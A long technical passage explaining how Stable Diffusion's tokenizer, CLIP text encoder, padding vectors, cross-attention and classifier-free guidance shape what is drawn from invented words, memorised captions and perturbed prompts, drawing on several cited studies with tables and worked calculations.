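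Some results don't easily fit a simple version of the explanation. Hybrids made by cutting the source words in the middle of a token worked just as well as those cut at token boundaries. The tokenizer splits each hybrid afresh, so some familiar fragments can survive such a cut, but not necessarily all the original tokens. One butterfly hybrid also produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, an unrelated model with a different tokenizer. Different splits might explain the failure, but so might differences in architecture and training data.

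Millière also made up words that contain no meaningful piece of a real word but resemble a certain type of name. Imitation Latin species names produced living things, and an invented German-sounding place name produced views of a German or Austrian village. Millière attributes this to letter combinations that are common in such names. These words may differ from the hybrids only in degree, since a typical Latin ending can be a token by itself.

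### How the encoder combines the fragments

Fraser (2026) invented the word "broomix" and reports in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion 1.5 consistently drew it as a cartoon character in the style of Franco-Belgian comics. Fraser doesn't give the word's tokens, so the split used here is only an illustration.

Suppose the tokenizer divides "broomix" into "broom" and "ix". In the prompt "a broomix", the start token is at position 0, "a" at 1, "broom" at 2, "ix" at 3 and the end token at 4. Each fragment has its own token embedding, which CLIP learned from the real words that contain it. For "ix", these might include the comic-book name Asterix. CLIP's tokenizer also distinguishes fragments that end a word from those that don't, so the "broom" in "broomix" has a separate embedding from the complete word "broom". Any similarity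 between the two embeddings comes from training.

The text encoder then combines the fragments. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 2 contains nothing about the ending, while the vectors from position 3 onward can include information from both fragments. CLIP's training included many rare real words that the tokenizer also splits, so the encoder has learned to combine fragments into meanings, and it applies the same weights to an invented word. The image shows a cartoon character if the resulting vectors lie in a region that the denoising network draws that way.

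This also suggests why some invented words are more consistent than others. The prompt embedding is the same for every seed, and only the starting noise changes. If the embedding lies well inside the region for one concept, different noise changes the pose or the background but not the subject. If it lies close to a boundary, the noise can determine which of two subjects appears, which may be what happened with the phrase that produced images of bugs half the time.

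This explanation depends heavily on how the tokenizer actually splits the word. If it produced "broo" and "mix" instead, the tokens would not include "broom" or the comic-book ending. Byte pair encoding sets the boundaries by frequency, so they may not fall where a reader would put them. The Conversation noted that removing single characters from the DALL-E 2 gibberish corrupted the pictures in specific ways, and said existing explanations didn't cover this. The result fits the token explanation quite well, because deleting a letter can break one token and leave the others intact.

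### Sound-patterned words

Fraser's study, a preprint from February 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure whether the choice of fragments matters. It was inspired by "Crungus", an invented word that internet users discovered in 2022 and that reliably produced the same kind of creature. Fraser suspects that the word's parts recall words such as "crush", "dungeon" and "fungus".

To test the idea, Fraser built 200 new words from letter groups that tend to go with certain meanings in English, such as "cr-" for impact and "-oid" for things that resemble something else. For comparison, Fraser used 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, and four words already known to produce consistent pictures, including "Crungus" and "mushroom". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew each word or string with the same 16 seeds, which gave 5,664 images. Fraser then used CLIP to find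 the most similar image to each one among the others. A word's purity is the share of its 16 images whose closest match came from the same word.

| Words | Number | Mean purity | Median purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-patterned | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Known to be consistent | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The sound-patterned words were clearly more consistent than the random pronounceable ones, by 0.55 standard deviations, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If images matched at random, purity would be about 15/5,663, or 0.0026, but even the random unpronounceable strings scored more than 50 times that. Much of the consistency evidently comes from giving the model the same string each time, whatever the string is.

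Fraser attributes the advantage of the sound-patterned words to their sound associations, but the groups also differ in other ways. The patterns for the random pronounceable words allow three to five letters, while the sound-patterned words have five to nine. Longer words may split into more tokens, and pieces taken from English words may match longer, more familiar tokens. Fraser doesn't report how the words were split, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The encoder has no access to sound, so it must have learned any sound associations from spelling.

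Seven of the sound-patterned words (3.5%) had a perfect purity of 1, compared with 2% of the words in each random group. With so few cases, that difference means little. Fraser excluded four of the seven because they pointed to something that already existed. "Crashor", for example, contains the whole word "crash". The three that remained were "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced dune buggies, and "broomix". But "crashax" also contains "crash", and "broomix" contains "broom", so applying the rule consistently would leave only "snudgeoid". Fraser also calls "-ix" arguably the strongest letter group in the study, yet words with that ending had the lowest average purity of all eight endings, at 0.295. "Crungus" appears only as one of the four comparison words. The study gives no separate result for it and doesn't test the explanation of its parts.

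An earlier study found a weaker but broader effect of spelling. People tend to match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, built 648 words, half from letters associated with sharp shapes, such as k, t and i, and half from "round" letters, such as b, m and o. They used a Stable Diffusion model with an OpenCLIP text encoder, as in version 2.x, to draw an object shaped like each word. They then scored the pictures with CLIP along a direction from "round" adjectives to "sharp" ones. In a random pair of one sharp word and one round word, the sharp word has the sharper pictures 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

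People could also see some of this difference. When shown two pictures and two words, they matched "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time, but other pairs of invented words only 55%. Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open how much of the effect comes from tokenisation.

Later work casts doubt on the comparison with human hearing. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, tested two CLIP models on pairs of shapes that differed only in whether their outlines were curved or jagged. The models matched the shapes with ordinary adjectives about 80% of the time, but did not consistently match them with the invented words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the 2023 method picks up links between the spelling and meaning of English words instead of a general link between sound and shape. They cite a replication with Japanese models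 that did not find the expected effect. This matters less for Stable Diffusion's sensitivity than for psychology, because associations learned from English spelling are enough to give an invented word a definite picture.

### Pictures between two concepts

If the fragments of a word point to different things, the combined vector may lie between two concepts. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested what Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws there. They took 1,000 random pairs of common nouns, encoded "a photo of a ___" with each noun, and mixed the two prompt embeddings:

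e = r e_A + (1 − r) e_B.

Here r is the share of noun A. Ten images were generated per mixture, and CLIP scores were used to decide whether each image showed A, B or both.

| Share of noun A | Both nouns in at least 2 of 10 images | Both nouns in at least 5 of 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 5% |

The midpoint often gave a definite picture of both things. A calf and a cave became a calf in a cave, while armour and a spider became an armoured spider. Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that objects share a scene if they often appear together in photographs, and merge if one noun can describe the other. The percentages depend on how well CLIP recognises the objects. If CLIP wrongly detected a second object in 5% of images, about 9% of mixtures would reach the two-image threshold by mistake.

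Matsuhira and colleagues then tried 242 invented words. For "calve", which they treat as invented although it is an English verb, the nearest real words were "calf" and "cave". Between 55% and 71% of the words, depending on the method, produced both of their nearest concepts in at least two of ten images. The setting with the highest rate also made the most abstract pictures, which are easier to mistake for several things.

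For these words, however, the researchers replaced CLIP's text encoder with one that reads pronunciation, which they had trained to place an invented word near real words that sound like it. They also left out words that lay much closer to one neighbour than to the other. The experiment is good evidence that the denoising network can draw both concepts from a vector between them, but it doesn't show that CLIP places invented words there.

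### A camel made partly of cashmere

Mixtures also help to explain why tokens that seem to have nothing to do with an object can contribute to its picture. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, present a method called Conceptor that rebuilds a concept from the token embeddings of other words. It starts with 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion has drawn of, say, a camel, and looks for a vector

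w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀,

where each wᵢ is a token embedding from the vocabulary and each weight αᵢ is zero or positive. A small network assigns the weights. Its training rewards weights that help the denoising network predict the noise in noisy copies of the camel pictures when w* replaces the word in the prompt.

The mixtures reproduced the original pictures well. Over 188 concepts, their FID was 9.8 (lower means a closer match), compared with 7.1 between two separate sets of the original pictures and 18.2 for the best competing method. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the process with different pictures and starting weights, 72% to 80% of the ten most important tokens stayed the same.

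To find out which tokens mattered for a single picture, the researchers removed them from the mixture one by one, redrew the picture with the same seed, and kept only the tokens whose removal made a clear difference. A camel got its skin texture and colour from "cashmere", and a snake was a combination of "gecko" and "twisted". For the word "crane", reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine, so the bird had contributed to its shape. A search for words of similar meaning could easily miss these visual connections. When the researchers instead used the 50 tokens with the highest CLIP similarity to the pictures, the mixtures reproduced the originals less well.

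A token's contribution also depends on what surrounds it. On its own, "link" produced a video-game character of that name, but in the mixture for a bridge it added a solid span between the two sides. The fragments of an invented word may behave the same way, so drawing each one separately may not show what they do together.

The decomposition shows that "cashmere" can help produce a picture of a camel, but it doesn't show that the model uses "cashmere" when someone types "camel". The vocabulary has more than 49,000 token embeddings in only 768 dimensions, so very different combinations can add up to the same vector. Conceptor also adds its tokens at one position, whereas the fragments of a typed word occupy neighbouring positions and interact inside the encoder.

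No typed text produces the mixture w*, the midpoint between "calf" and "cave", or the embeddings that a program optimises directly. Fragments can explain how a typed string reaches a particular part of the embedding space, but not why the model draws definite objects from vectors that correspond to no text.

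## Which positions in the prompt embedding decide what is drawn?

An invented word such as "broomix" occupies only two or three positions in the prompt embedding, but it changes the vectors at every later position. In a short prompt, most of those later positions hold the end token and padding. The change that removed the bicycle also came from the end of the prompt, either from the added characters or from the positions after them.

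CLIP's training loss uses only the end token's vector, but the denoising network reads all 77 vectors in the prompt embedding. Version 1.x pads short prompts by repeating the end token. The first end token's vector is the one trained to summarize the prompt, and CLIP computes the dozens of padding vectors after it from the same token and the same words.

### Seventy near-copies

The vectors at these positions are very similar. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) collected the end and padding vectors of a prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.x and kept only their strongest shared directions. Across 100 pictures, about eight directions were enough to reproduce the original almost exactly, with a structural similarity of 0.992 out of 1. But in *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that padding vectors become less similar to the end token's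 vector the further they are from the end token. Similarity falls faster for a prompt with two people doing different things than for a prompt with one person.

Near-copies can matter in cross-attention through sheer number. Suppose that a prompt has 70 padding positions and that, for one image region, each padding vector has a score of 0 and the word "cat" has a score of 2. The softmax then gives

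cat: e² / (e² + 70) = 7.39 / 77.39 ≈ 0.10,

padding: 70 / (e² + 70) = 70 / 77.39 ≈ 0.90.

The word "cat" gets more than seven times the weight of any single padding vector, but the 70 padding vectors together get about 90% of the weight. To match the padding's total weight, "cat" would need a score of ln 70, or about 4.2. If the 70 vectors were identical, they would act exactly like one of them with its score raised by ln 70.

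This toy case ignores the start token, which takes most of the weight in practice. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found that its average share was above 0.9 in version 1.5. Including it shrinks the other weights without changing their ratio. If the start token takes 90% in the example, the padding keeps 9% and "cat" 1%.

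Because of the causal mask, the start token's vector contains nothing about the prompt and is the same for every prompt. All the information from the text has to reach the image through the small share of weight left for the other positions. The start token is still necessary. When Yu and colleagues set its vector to zero in version 1.4, the picture broke down, whereas zeroing any other single vector left the content in place. Yi and colleagues think it mainly regulates how much weight the other positions get.

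### Exchanging the end of the prompt

Yi and colleagues tested whether the word vectors or the end and padding vectors have more influence on the picture. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the word vectors of one prompt with the end and padding vectors of the other. By three automatic measures of how well a picture fits a text, the pictures were closer to the prompt that supplied the end and padding vectors. The object in particular tended to come from that prompt, while attributes such as "brown" sometimes came from the word vectors.

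Yi and colleagues offer two explanations. The end positions come after the whole text, so they can summarise it, and they usually far outnumber the words. The exchange moved the end token's vector together with the padding, which consists of copies of that token, so it doesn't show how much the end token contributes on its own. In a smaller test on version 1.4, described in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) found that exchanging only the end token's vector had no visible effect, while exchanging the padding as well produced the other prompt's picture. This would be expected if the end token's vector is just one of many similar ones.

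The exchanged vectors also had most of their effect early. When Yi and colleagues used them for only the first few of the 50 denoising steps and then restored the original vectors, the pictures still matched the other prompt nearly as well as when the exchanged vectors were used for all 50.

Single-word edits seem to contradict these results. In version 1.4, Yu and colleagues turned a dog into a cat by replacing one word vector, while the end token and all the padding still came from the prompt about a dog. They also turned a picture of a waterfall between mountains into a cartoon by keeping the word vectors and taking the padding from a description of the style. They concluded that the words carry the content and the padding mainly carries the style.

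Much of the contradiction may come from the choice of examples. A description of a cartoon style names no object that could conflict with the waterfall, whereas "a brown chair" does conflict with the bird. Yi and colleagues similarly explain that colours from the words survive because they need not conflict with an object from the padding. A dog and a cat also have roughly the same shape, so the padding could have fixed the outline of a four-legged animal while the word vector determined which animal it became. This would fit Yu and colleagues' observation that the layout stayed the same, but nobody seems to have tested it with objects of very different shapes. Yu and colleagues also rely on selected pictures as evidence, while Yi and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs.

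Yu and colleagues' own supplement contains evidence against a strict division into content and style. For the prompt "A photo of dog", they set the vectors of all the words and the end token to zero, and the model still drew a dog. When they also set the first six padding vectors to zero, the dog disappeared. When they instead removed the last 37 padding vectors, the model still drew the dog. At least in this example, the padding contained enough information to draw the dog, and the padding vectors nearest to the words mattered most.

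### Pictures copied from the training data

The most detailed tests of the padding concern memorisation, in which the model reproduces a picture from its training data. Kim and No collected 458 captions that each made version 1.4 reproduce the same training image with all ten seeds they tried. They then changed parts of the prompt embedding and compared the new picture with the one from the unaltered embedding.

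They measured copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images. Following earlier work, they counted a score above 0.5 as a copy. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well the new picture fits the caption.

| Change to the prompt embedding | SSCD | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| End token's vector set to zero | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Padding replaced by copies of the end token's vector | 0.85 | 0.32 |
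| Words and end token replaced by the average padding vector | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Words and padding replaced by the end token's vector | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Word vectors set to zero | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Removing the end token's vector made almost no difference, but removing the padding produced an entirely different picture. Kim and No conclude that the padding has the most influence and the word vectors surprisingly little.

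The padding seems to matter because there is so much of it. It fills nearly 60 positions for a typical memorised caption, so removing it is a much larger change than removing one vector. A fairer comparison fills the word positions with either the end token's vector or the average padding vector. The two scores are practically the same (0.49 and 0.50), which suggests that a single padding vector is about as informative as the end token's.

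The word vectors also matter more than Kim and No suggest. Without them, the score fell to 0.42, below the threshold for a copy.

After the padding was removed, the pictures no longer resembled the memorised ones, but the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, fell no further than it did when the words were removed. The score dropped sharply only when Kim and No removed the end token's vector as well as the padding, leaving just the start token and the words. The end token therefore appears to be important only when the padding, which consists of copies of it, is gone.

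Setting vectors to zero is also a rather unnatural test, because almost 60 zero vectors still take a share of the attention and can leave less for the words. Kim and No's proposed remedy avoids this problem by replacing the padding token with "!" before the text encoder processes the prompt. This lowered the SSCD to 0.14 and left the CLIP score at 0.32. When they also set the end token's vector to zero, the SSCD fell to 0.08. Setting the nearest 70% of the padding vectors to zero gave an SSCD of 0.10.

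Replacing the padding token also restored variety. With the original padding, different seeds produced almost identical pictures for these captions, with an average LPIPS difference of 0.04. Replacing it raised the difference to 0.64. An older remedy, adding randomly chosen tokens to the caption, left the SSCD at 0.58. So these captions are unusually resistant to random changes in wording, unlike the bicycle prompt, and results from them may not apply to prompts in general.

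### Does the duplication cause memorisation?

Kim and No argue that version 1.4 memorises so much mainly because of its repeated end tokens. Their strongest evidence is that version 2.1, which they say pads with "!" instead of the end token, memorises less. An earlier search for memorised captions found 86 that reproduced a single training image exactly in version 1.4 but only four in version 2.1. When Kim and No plotted vectors from the type of text encoder that version 2.1 uses, the padding formed a group separate from the end token. This supports their claim that version 2.1 pads with "!", though the published settings files for 2.x conflict.

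However, version 2.1 also has a different text encoder. Its developers removed duplicate pictures from the training data too, which is the usual explanation for the drop in memorisation. Kim and No reject that explanation because earlier work found that removing duplicates doesn't eliminate memorisation. But it could still reduce memorisation considerably, and comparing two finished models can't separate the causes. That would require training the same model twice on the same data with different padding.

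The success of the remedy shows that reproducing the picture from its caption depends on the padding vectors, but not that their repetition caused the memorisation. Version 1.4 learned to link a particular training picture to a prompt embedding with repeated end tokens, so replacing most of that embedding could break the link even if something else had caused it, such as the same picture appearing hundreds of times in the data. A program can also produce memorised images from embeddings that have little to do with their captions.

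### Trigger tokens

An earlier account of memorisation focused on trigger tokens, the few tokens in a memorised caption that attract most of the attention. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared memorised captions with 500 ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For ordinary prompts, the start token received more than 80% of the attention at every step, and its share grew during denoising. For memorised captions, it received very little, and the attention went instead to particular words and to the end and padding positions throughout denoising.

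Ren and colleagues measured the spread of attention by its entropy,

E = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the average weight on position i. One might expect concentration on a few trigger tokens to lower the entropy, and Kim and No summarise the result that way. Ren and colleagues found mostly the opposite. Ordinary prompts have low entropy in the later steps because nearly all the attention is on the start token. If that token has a weight of 0.9 and the other 76 positions share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.76. If it has only 0.2 and ten trigger positions have 0.08 each, the entropy is about 2.3. Memorised captions had the lower entropy only near the first step, when ordinary prompts also spread their attention over many words.

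The trigger account and the padding account are at least partly compatible. A trigger is a token in the caption, and replacing it changes the picture. The text encoder passes information about that token to every later position, including the padding. The token can therefore decide what is drawn even if the vector at its own position matters little after encoding. Kim and No also distinguish the token from its vector, and they accept the earlier results for changes made before the encoder.

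The type of memorisation also affects which positions matter. Ren and colleagues used an existing classification. In exact matching, one caption reproduces one training image. In retrieval, a caption produces images that match a subset of the training images. In template memorisation, a group of similar captions produces variations of the same design. Attention to the end and padding positions was highest for exact matching. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because each of these captions is unique, and the end positions combine information from the whole caption. Captions in the other two groups share a few words, which the model can overfit to.

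Kim and No restricted their main tests to exact matches, which favoured captions that depend on the padding. When they tried their remedy on all 500 candidate captions from the earlier search, which include the other types of memorisation, the SSCD was 0.39, compared with 0.08 in the main tests. That set also contains unreliable examples, so the type of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

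### Why studies of padding disagree

The studies seem to conflict even more in cases that don't involve memorisation. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the prompt "a man without glasses" usually produces a man with glasses. Li and colleagues tried to remove the glasses by editing the prompt embedding directly. Setting the vector for "glasses" to zero did not work, and neither did setting all the end and padding vectors to zero. The glasses disappeared only when all of these vectors were set to zero together.

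Either the word or the end and padding positions could therefore supply the object. The model often draws glasses for the prompt "a man" too, though, so the glasses that remained after one group of vectors was removed could have come partly from "man". But the same redundancy appeared with a puppy, which the model still drew after Li and colleagues set the prompt's end and padding vectors to zero.

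Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, reached a very different conclusion about later models. They used a gentler test than replacing vectors with zeros. They encoded a prompt of only padding to get "clean" padding vectors with no trace of the user's words. Then they generated pictures after replacing either the original padding or the words with these clean vectors, using 500 prompts and ten seeds for each model.

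They compared these pictures with normal ones using KID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. A lower KID means the two sets are more similar. Besides Stable Diffusion, they tested FLUX, a later model with a similar design to Stable Diffusion 3, and two models whose text encoders had been trained for image generation.

| Model | Text encoder during image training | KID, words with clean padding | KID, padding without the words |
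|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the three models with frozen text encoders, replacing the padding made practically no difference, and the padding alone produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. In LLaMA-UNet, which combines a language model with a denoising network, the padding alone produced pictures closer to the normal ones than the words alone did. Toker, Galil and colleagues conclude that a text encoder learns to put useful information into the padding only if it is trained for image generation.

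That rule can't be right for version 1.x, whose text encoder was also frozen. Yu and colleagues generated a dog from the padding vectors alone, and when Yi and colleagues swapped vectors between prompts, the object drawn came from the prompt that supplied the end and padding vectors. These results contradict the general rule but not the measurements in *Padding Tone*, which tested no 1.x model.

The padding token plausibly explains the difference. CLIP learned to gather information from the whole text at the end token, and it does the same at the copies of that token used as padding. It did not learn to do this at "!", so if versions 2.x pad with "!", their padding should contain much less information about the prompt.

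One of version 3's text encoders is the same CLIP ViT-L/14 as in version 1.x and also uses end tokens as padding, yet clean padding barely changed version 3's pictures. So repeated end tokens alone don't make the padding important. Version 3 also has a separate summary vector and other encoders that use different padding, and its denoising network learned to combine all of these. Since they provide much of the same information, the network may not have learned to rely much on the copies in the padding.

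Memorised captions explain another part of the disagreement, since Kim and No's most dramatic results come from them. They don't explain all of it, because Yi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used ordinary prompts and found that the padding in version 1.x could still determine the object.

The studies also test different things, since the padding may be able to supply an object even if the model doesn't need it to. When Kim and No replaced the padding token for 1,500 ordinary prompts in version 1.4, the average CLIP score stayed at 0.35. The pictures still fitted their prompts, though exchanging the padding for that of another prompt would probably have changed many of them. This makes sense if version 1.x receives the same information several times. Removing one source then does little harm, but padding that contains a different object conflicts with the other sources, and the model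 often draws the padding's object.

Differences in model version, padding token and choice of captions together account for most of the conflict. The explanation would be stronger if someone repeated the clean-padding test on version 1.4 with ordinary prompts and measured how much each picture changed. Kim and No's "!" replacement only approximates clean padding, because the "!" tokens still come after the prompt, so their vectors can contain information from it.

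### Padding as working space

FLUX does not use what its text encoder puts into the padding positions, but it can store information about the image there later. This is possible because FLUX, like Stable Diffusion 3, updates the text vectors while it generates the image.

Toker, Galil and colleagues replaced either the words or the padding with clean vectors before every attention layer at every step. When they kept only the words, the pictures had a CLIP score of 0.33 with the prompt, the same as normal pictures. When they kept only the padding, the score was 0.22, compared with 0.10 when they replaced both. The padding had therefore acquired some information about the prompt during denoising, though much less than the words contained. For "two dogs writing poetry", the padding alone preserved several visual features of the normal picture but not the poetry.

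The researchers compare the padding to registers, spare positions where a network can store intermediate results. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that in a diffusion transformer, individual padding tokens attended to different meaningful regions of the image even when the prompt was empty. *VSF* (2025) describes a method that steers the picture away from a second, unwanted prompt by reversing the sign of that prompt's values. Also reversing the values of its padding considerably reduced image quality, so the method discards that padding but keeps the main prompt's padding. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies the register idea to the fixed text that newer models place around a prompt, mainly in the Qwen-Image family.

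Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL can't use padding in this way. Their cross-attention passes information only from the text to the image, so the padding vectors stay the same from the first step to the last.

### What this means for a changed prompt

In version 1.x, the seven words of the bicycle prompt are at positions 1 to 7. Adding five characters leaves the vectors at those positions and the start token's vector unchanged, but can change the other 69 of the 77 vectors, at positions 8 to 76. At most five of these belong to the added characters, and the rest belong to the end token and its copies.

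This gives Zhuang and colleagues' search an advantage they may not have intended. Because the padding vectors closely resemble the end token's vector, a string chosen to move CLIP's summary vector probably moves all the padding vectors in a similar direction. In the toy case, if the values at the padding positions all shift by δ and the attention weights stay the same, the mix that an image region receives shifts by 0.90δ. If only one of the 70 vectors moved, the mix would shift by 0.013δ. Including the start token makes both shifts smaller, but the first is still 70 times the second.

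The duplication can't be the only cause of the sensitivity. The targeted searches with added English words worked on version 2.1, where the padding is probably "!" and contains little about the prompt. A single end token may be enough. When Toker, Galil and colleagues kept only the end token's vector and used clean vectors everywhere else, the CLIP score was 0.31 in version 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 against 0.34 in version XL. An added word that shifts this one vector can apparently affect a large part of what the model draws, even without copies.

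The effect of a change also depends on where it occurs in the prompt. Replacing "bicycle" with another noun changes its own vector and all the later ones, so the words, the end token and the padding mostly encode the new object. Adding characters at the end leaves the vector for "bicycle" unchanged, but the later vectors then conflict with it. The results for version 1.5 suggest that the image often follows the later positions in such a conflict, which would explain how an object can disappear while the prompt still names it. None of these experiments tested that directly on a perturbed prompt, for example by restoring the original padding and checking whether the bicycle returned.

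Changing one word's vector in the prompt embedding leaves information about that word in other vectors. To delete an object, Li and colleagues therefore combined its word vector with the end and padding vectors in one matrix and looked for the directions they had in common. Removing the two strongest directions was enough to delete a man's glasses or his beard. When they removed the 70 weakest instead, both remained.

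## How does the denoising network turn a shifted embedding into a different object?

In Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, a change to the prompt embedding can affect the picture only through cross-attention. If the vector at position j changes from eⱼ to eⱼ + δ, its key changes by W_K δ and its value changes by W_V δ. The key affects the position's attention weight, which multiplies the value.

For a small δ, one formula covers both effects. If an image region has the query q, gives position j the weight aⱼ and receives the mix o, that mix changes by

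Δo ≈ aⱼ [ W_V δ + (q · W_K δ / √d)(vⱼ − o) ],

where vⱼ is the old value at position j. The first term in the brackets is the new content, and the second is the result of the changed weight. The factor aⱼ multiplies both, so a small shift does little in regions that give the position almost no weight. A shift in a direction that both matrices map to zero does nothing at all, which is one reason why two shifts of equal length can have very different effects.

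### A reversal in the softmax

Larger shifts can change the weights considerably, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose that one image region gives "bicycle" a score of 2.0 and an added word a score of 1.5, and leave out all other positions. The weights are

bicycle: e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 7.39 / 11.87 ≈ 0.62,

added word: e^1.5 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 4.48 / 11.87 ≈ 0.38.

If a perturbation raises the second score to 2.5, the weights reverse to 0.38 and 0.62. The region now receives mostly the added word's value, although the vector for "bicycle" has not changed. Each increase of 1 in a score multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by e, or about 2.7.

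In version 1.5, the start token takes most of the weight, so the added word takes little from "bicycle". If the start token has 90% at first, the weight for "bicycle" falls from 0.062 to 0.058, while the weight for the added word rises from 0.038 to 0.096. The added word still overtakes "bicycle", but "bicycle" loses only 6% of its weight, and almost all of the added word's gain comes from the start token. The new content is then added to the old instead of replacing it, so a single reading of the prompt embedding doesn't explain why the bicycle disappears.

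However, the network reads the prompt embedding many times. Each cross-attention layer has several heads that perform the operation in parallel, each with its own matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 128 of these heads, so in 50 steps it reads the same 77 vectors 6,400 times. The vectors stay fixed while the queries change with the picture. If the first readings make a region slightly robot-like, its later queries may match the robot-like keys better, and the difference can grow. The design allows this feedback, but measuring its strength requires experiments.

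*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a method that computes the keys from the original prompt and the values from an altered one during part of the denoising process. For a prompt about two balls on a street, the paper shows pictures with the same layout and background but with mugs or pyramids in place of the balls. This is some evidence that values can change an object's identity even when the keys still come from the original word.

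### What guidance can and cannot explain

At a scale of 7.5, classifier-free guidance makes a perturbation's effect on the noise prediction 7.5 times as large, but it enlarges the original prompt's signal just as much. Let u = ε(z, c) − ε(z) be that signal and r = ε(z, c′) − ε(z, c) the change that the perturbation makes. With the perturbed prompt, the guided prediction is

ε̃(z, c′) = ε(z) + (1 + w)(u + r).

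If r is 0.3 times as long as u before guidance, it is still 0.3 times as long afterwards. Guidance alone therefore can't explain why the model draws the robot instead of the bicycle.

It can, however, turn a narrow lead into a decisive one. Ho and Salimans based their rule on an implicit classifier, which estimates how well a noisy grid fits the prompt. With such a classifier, guidance would give a grid z a probability proportional to

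p(z | c)^(1+w) / p(z)^w.

Suppose some grids lead to bicycles and others to robots, and that both kinds are equally common without a prompt. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 raises the odds between them to the power of 7.5. If the prompt favours bicycles by 55 to 45, guidance raises their share to 82%. A perturbation that shifts the prompt's odds to 45 to 55 lowers the guided share to 18%. Without guidance, the same perturbation would lower the share only from 55% to 45%.

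When the split between the two concepts is far from even, guidance reduces the effect of a small change to the embedding. For example, a perturbation that lowers the bicycle's share from 80% to 70% without guidance leaves it above 99% with guidance. Guidance would therefore make the model more sensitive near a boundary between two concepts and less sensitive elsewhere. Real sampling follows this calculation only roughly because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the guided prediction does not generally correspond exactly to any classifier.

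### Why the first steps matter most

The denoising network settles the outline of a picture before its details. Yi and colleagues explain this by the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are the broad areas of light and dark that form shapes, and high frequencies are fine details such as an animal's fur. Images are much stronger in the low frequencies, while random noise is about equally strong in all frequencies. Adding noise therefore hides the fur long before the animal's outline. Generation reverses this process, so the outline emerges first.

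They checked this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by comparing the outlines in the attention maps with those in the final pictures. The outlines quickly became similar, and in one example the map for each word had a recognisable shape after about ten of the 50 steps. In version 2.1, Zhang and colleagues could recognise the new object in the map from the first step in 83.6% of their successful one-word cases.

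If the layout is settled early, the text should also have most of its effect early. *eDiff-I* (2022) reported that late in denoising the network makes little use of the text embedding and relies mostly on what is already in the picture. *SOWing Information* (2024) describes a test in which only 100 of 1,000 denoising steps used the text. The final picture matched the text best when those 100 steps came near the beginning, and the text had almost no effect once the main content had settled.

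Yi and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions, using the prompt for only the first part of the 50 steps and the empty prompt for the rest. They used CLIP to measure how similar each result was to the picture made with the prompt throughout.

| Steps with the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
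| First 30 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| First 20 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| First 10 | 0.838 | 0.902 | 0.643 |
| None | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

Pictures made entirely without the prompt score above 0.5 for similarity, so the scale effectively starts there. Measured from that baseline, using the prompt for the first ten steps in version 1.5 provides about 65% of the possible gain, and using it for the first 20 provides 94%. PixArt-alpha, a transformer model that also uses cross-attention, needs the text for longer, and its first 20 steps provide only 46%. PixArt-alpha reached a similarity of 0.911 with text in only the first ten steps when it used a different sampling rule that takes 25 steps, so the timing depends on the sampler as well as the model.

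The prompt's contribution also shrinks during denoising. Yi and colleagues found that the size of the guidance term (1 + w) u fell as the picture took shape. They suggest that once the grid matches the prompt, little correction is needed.

### Changing the prompt halfway

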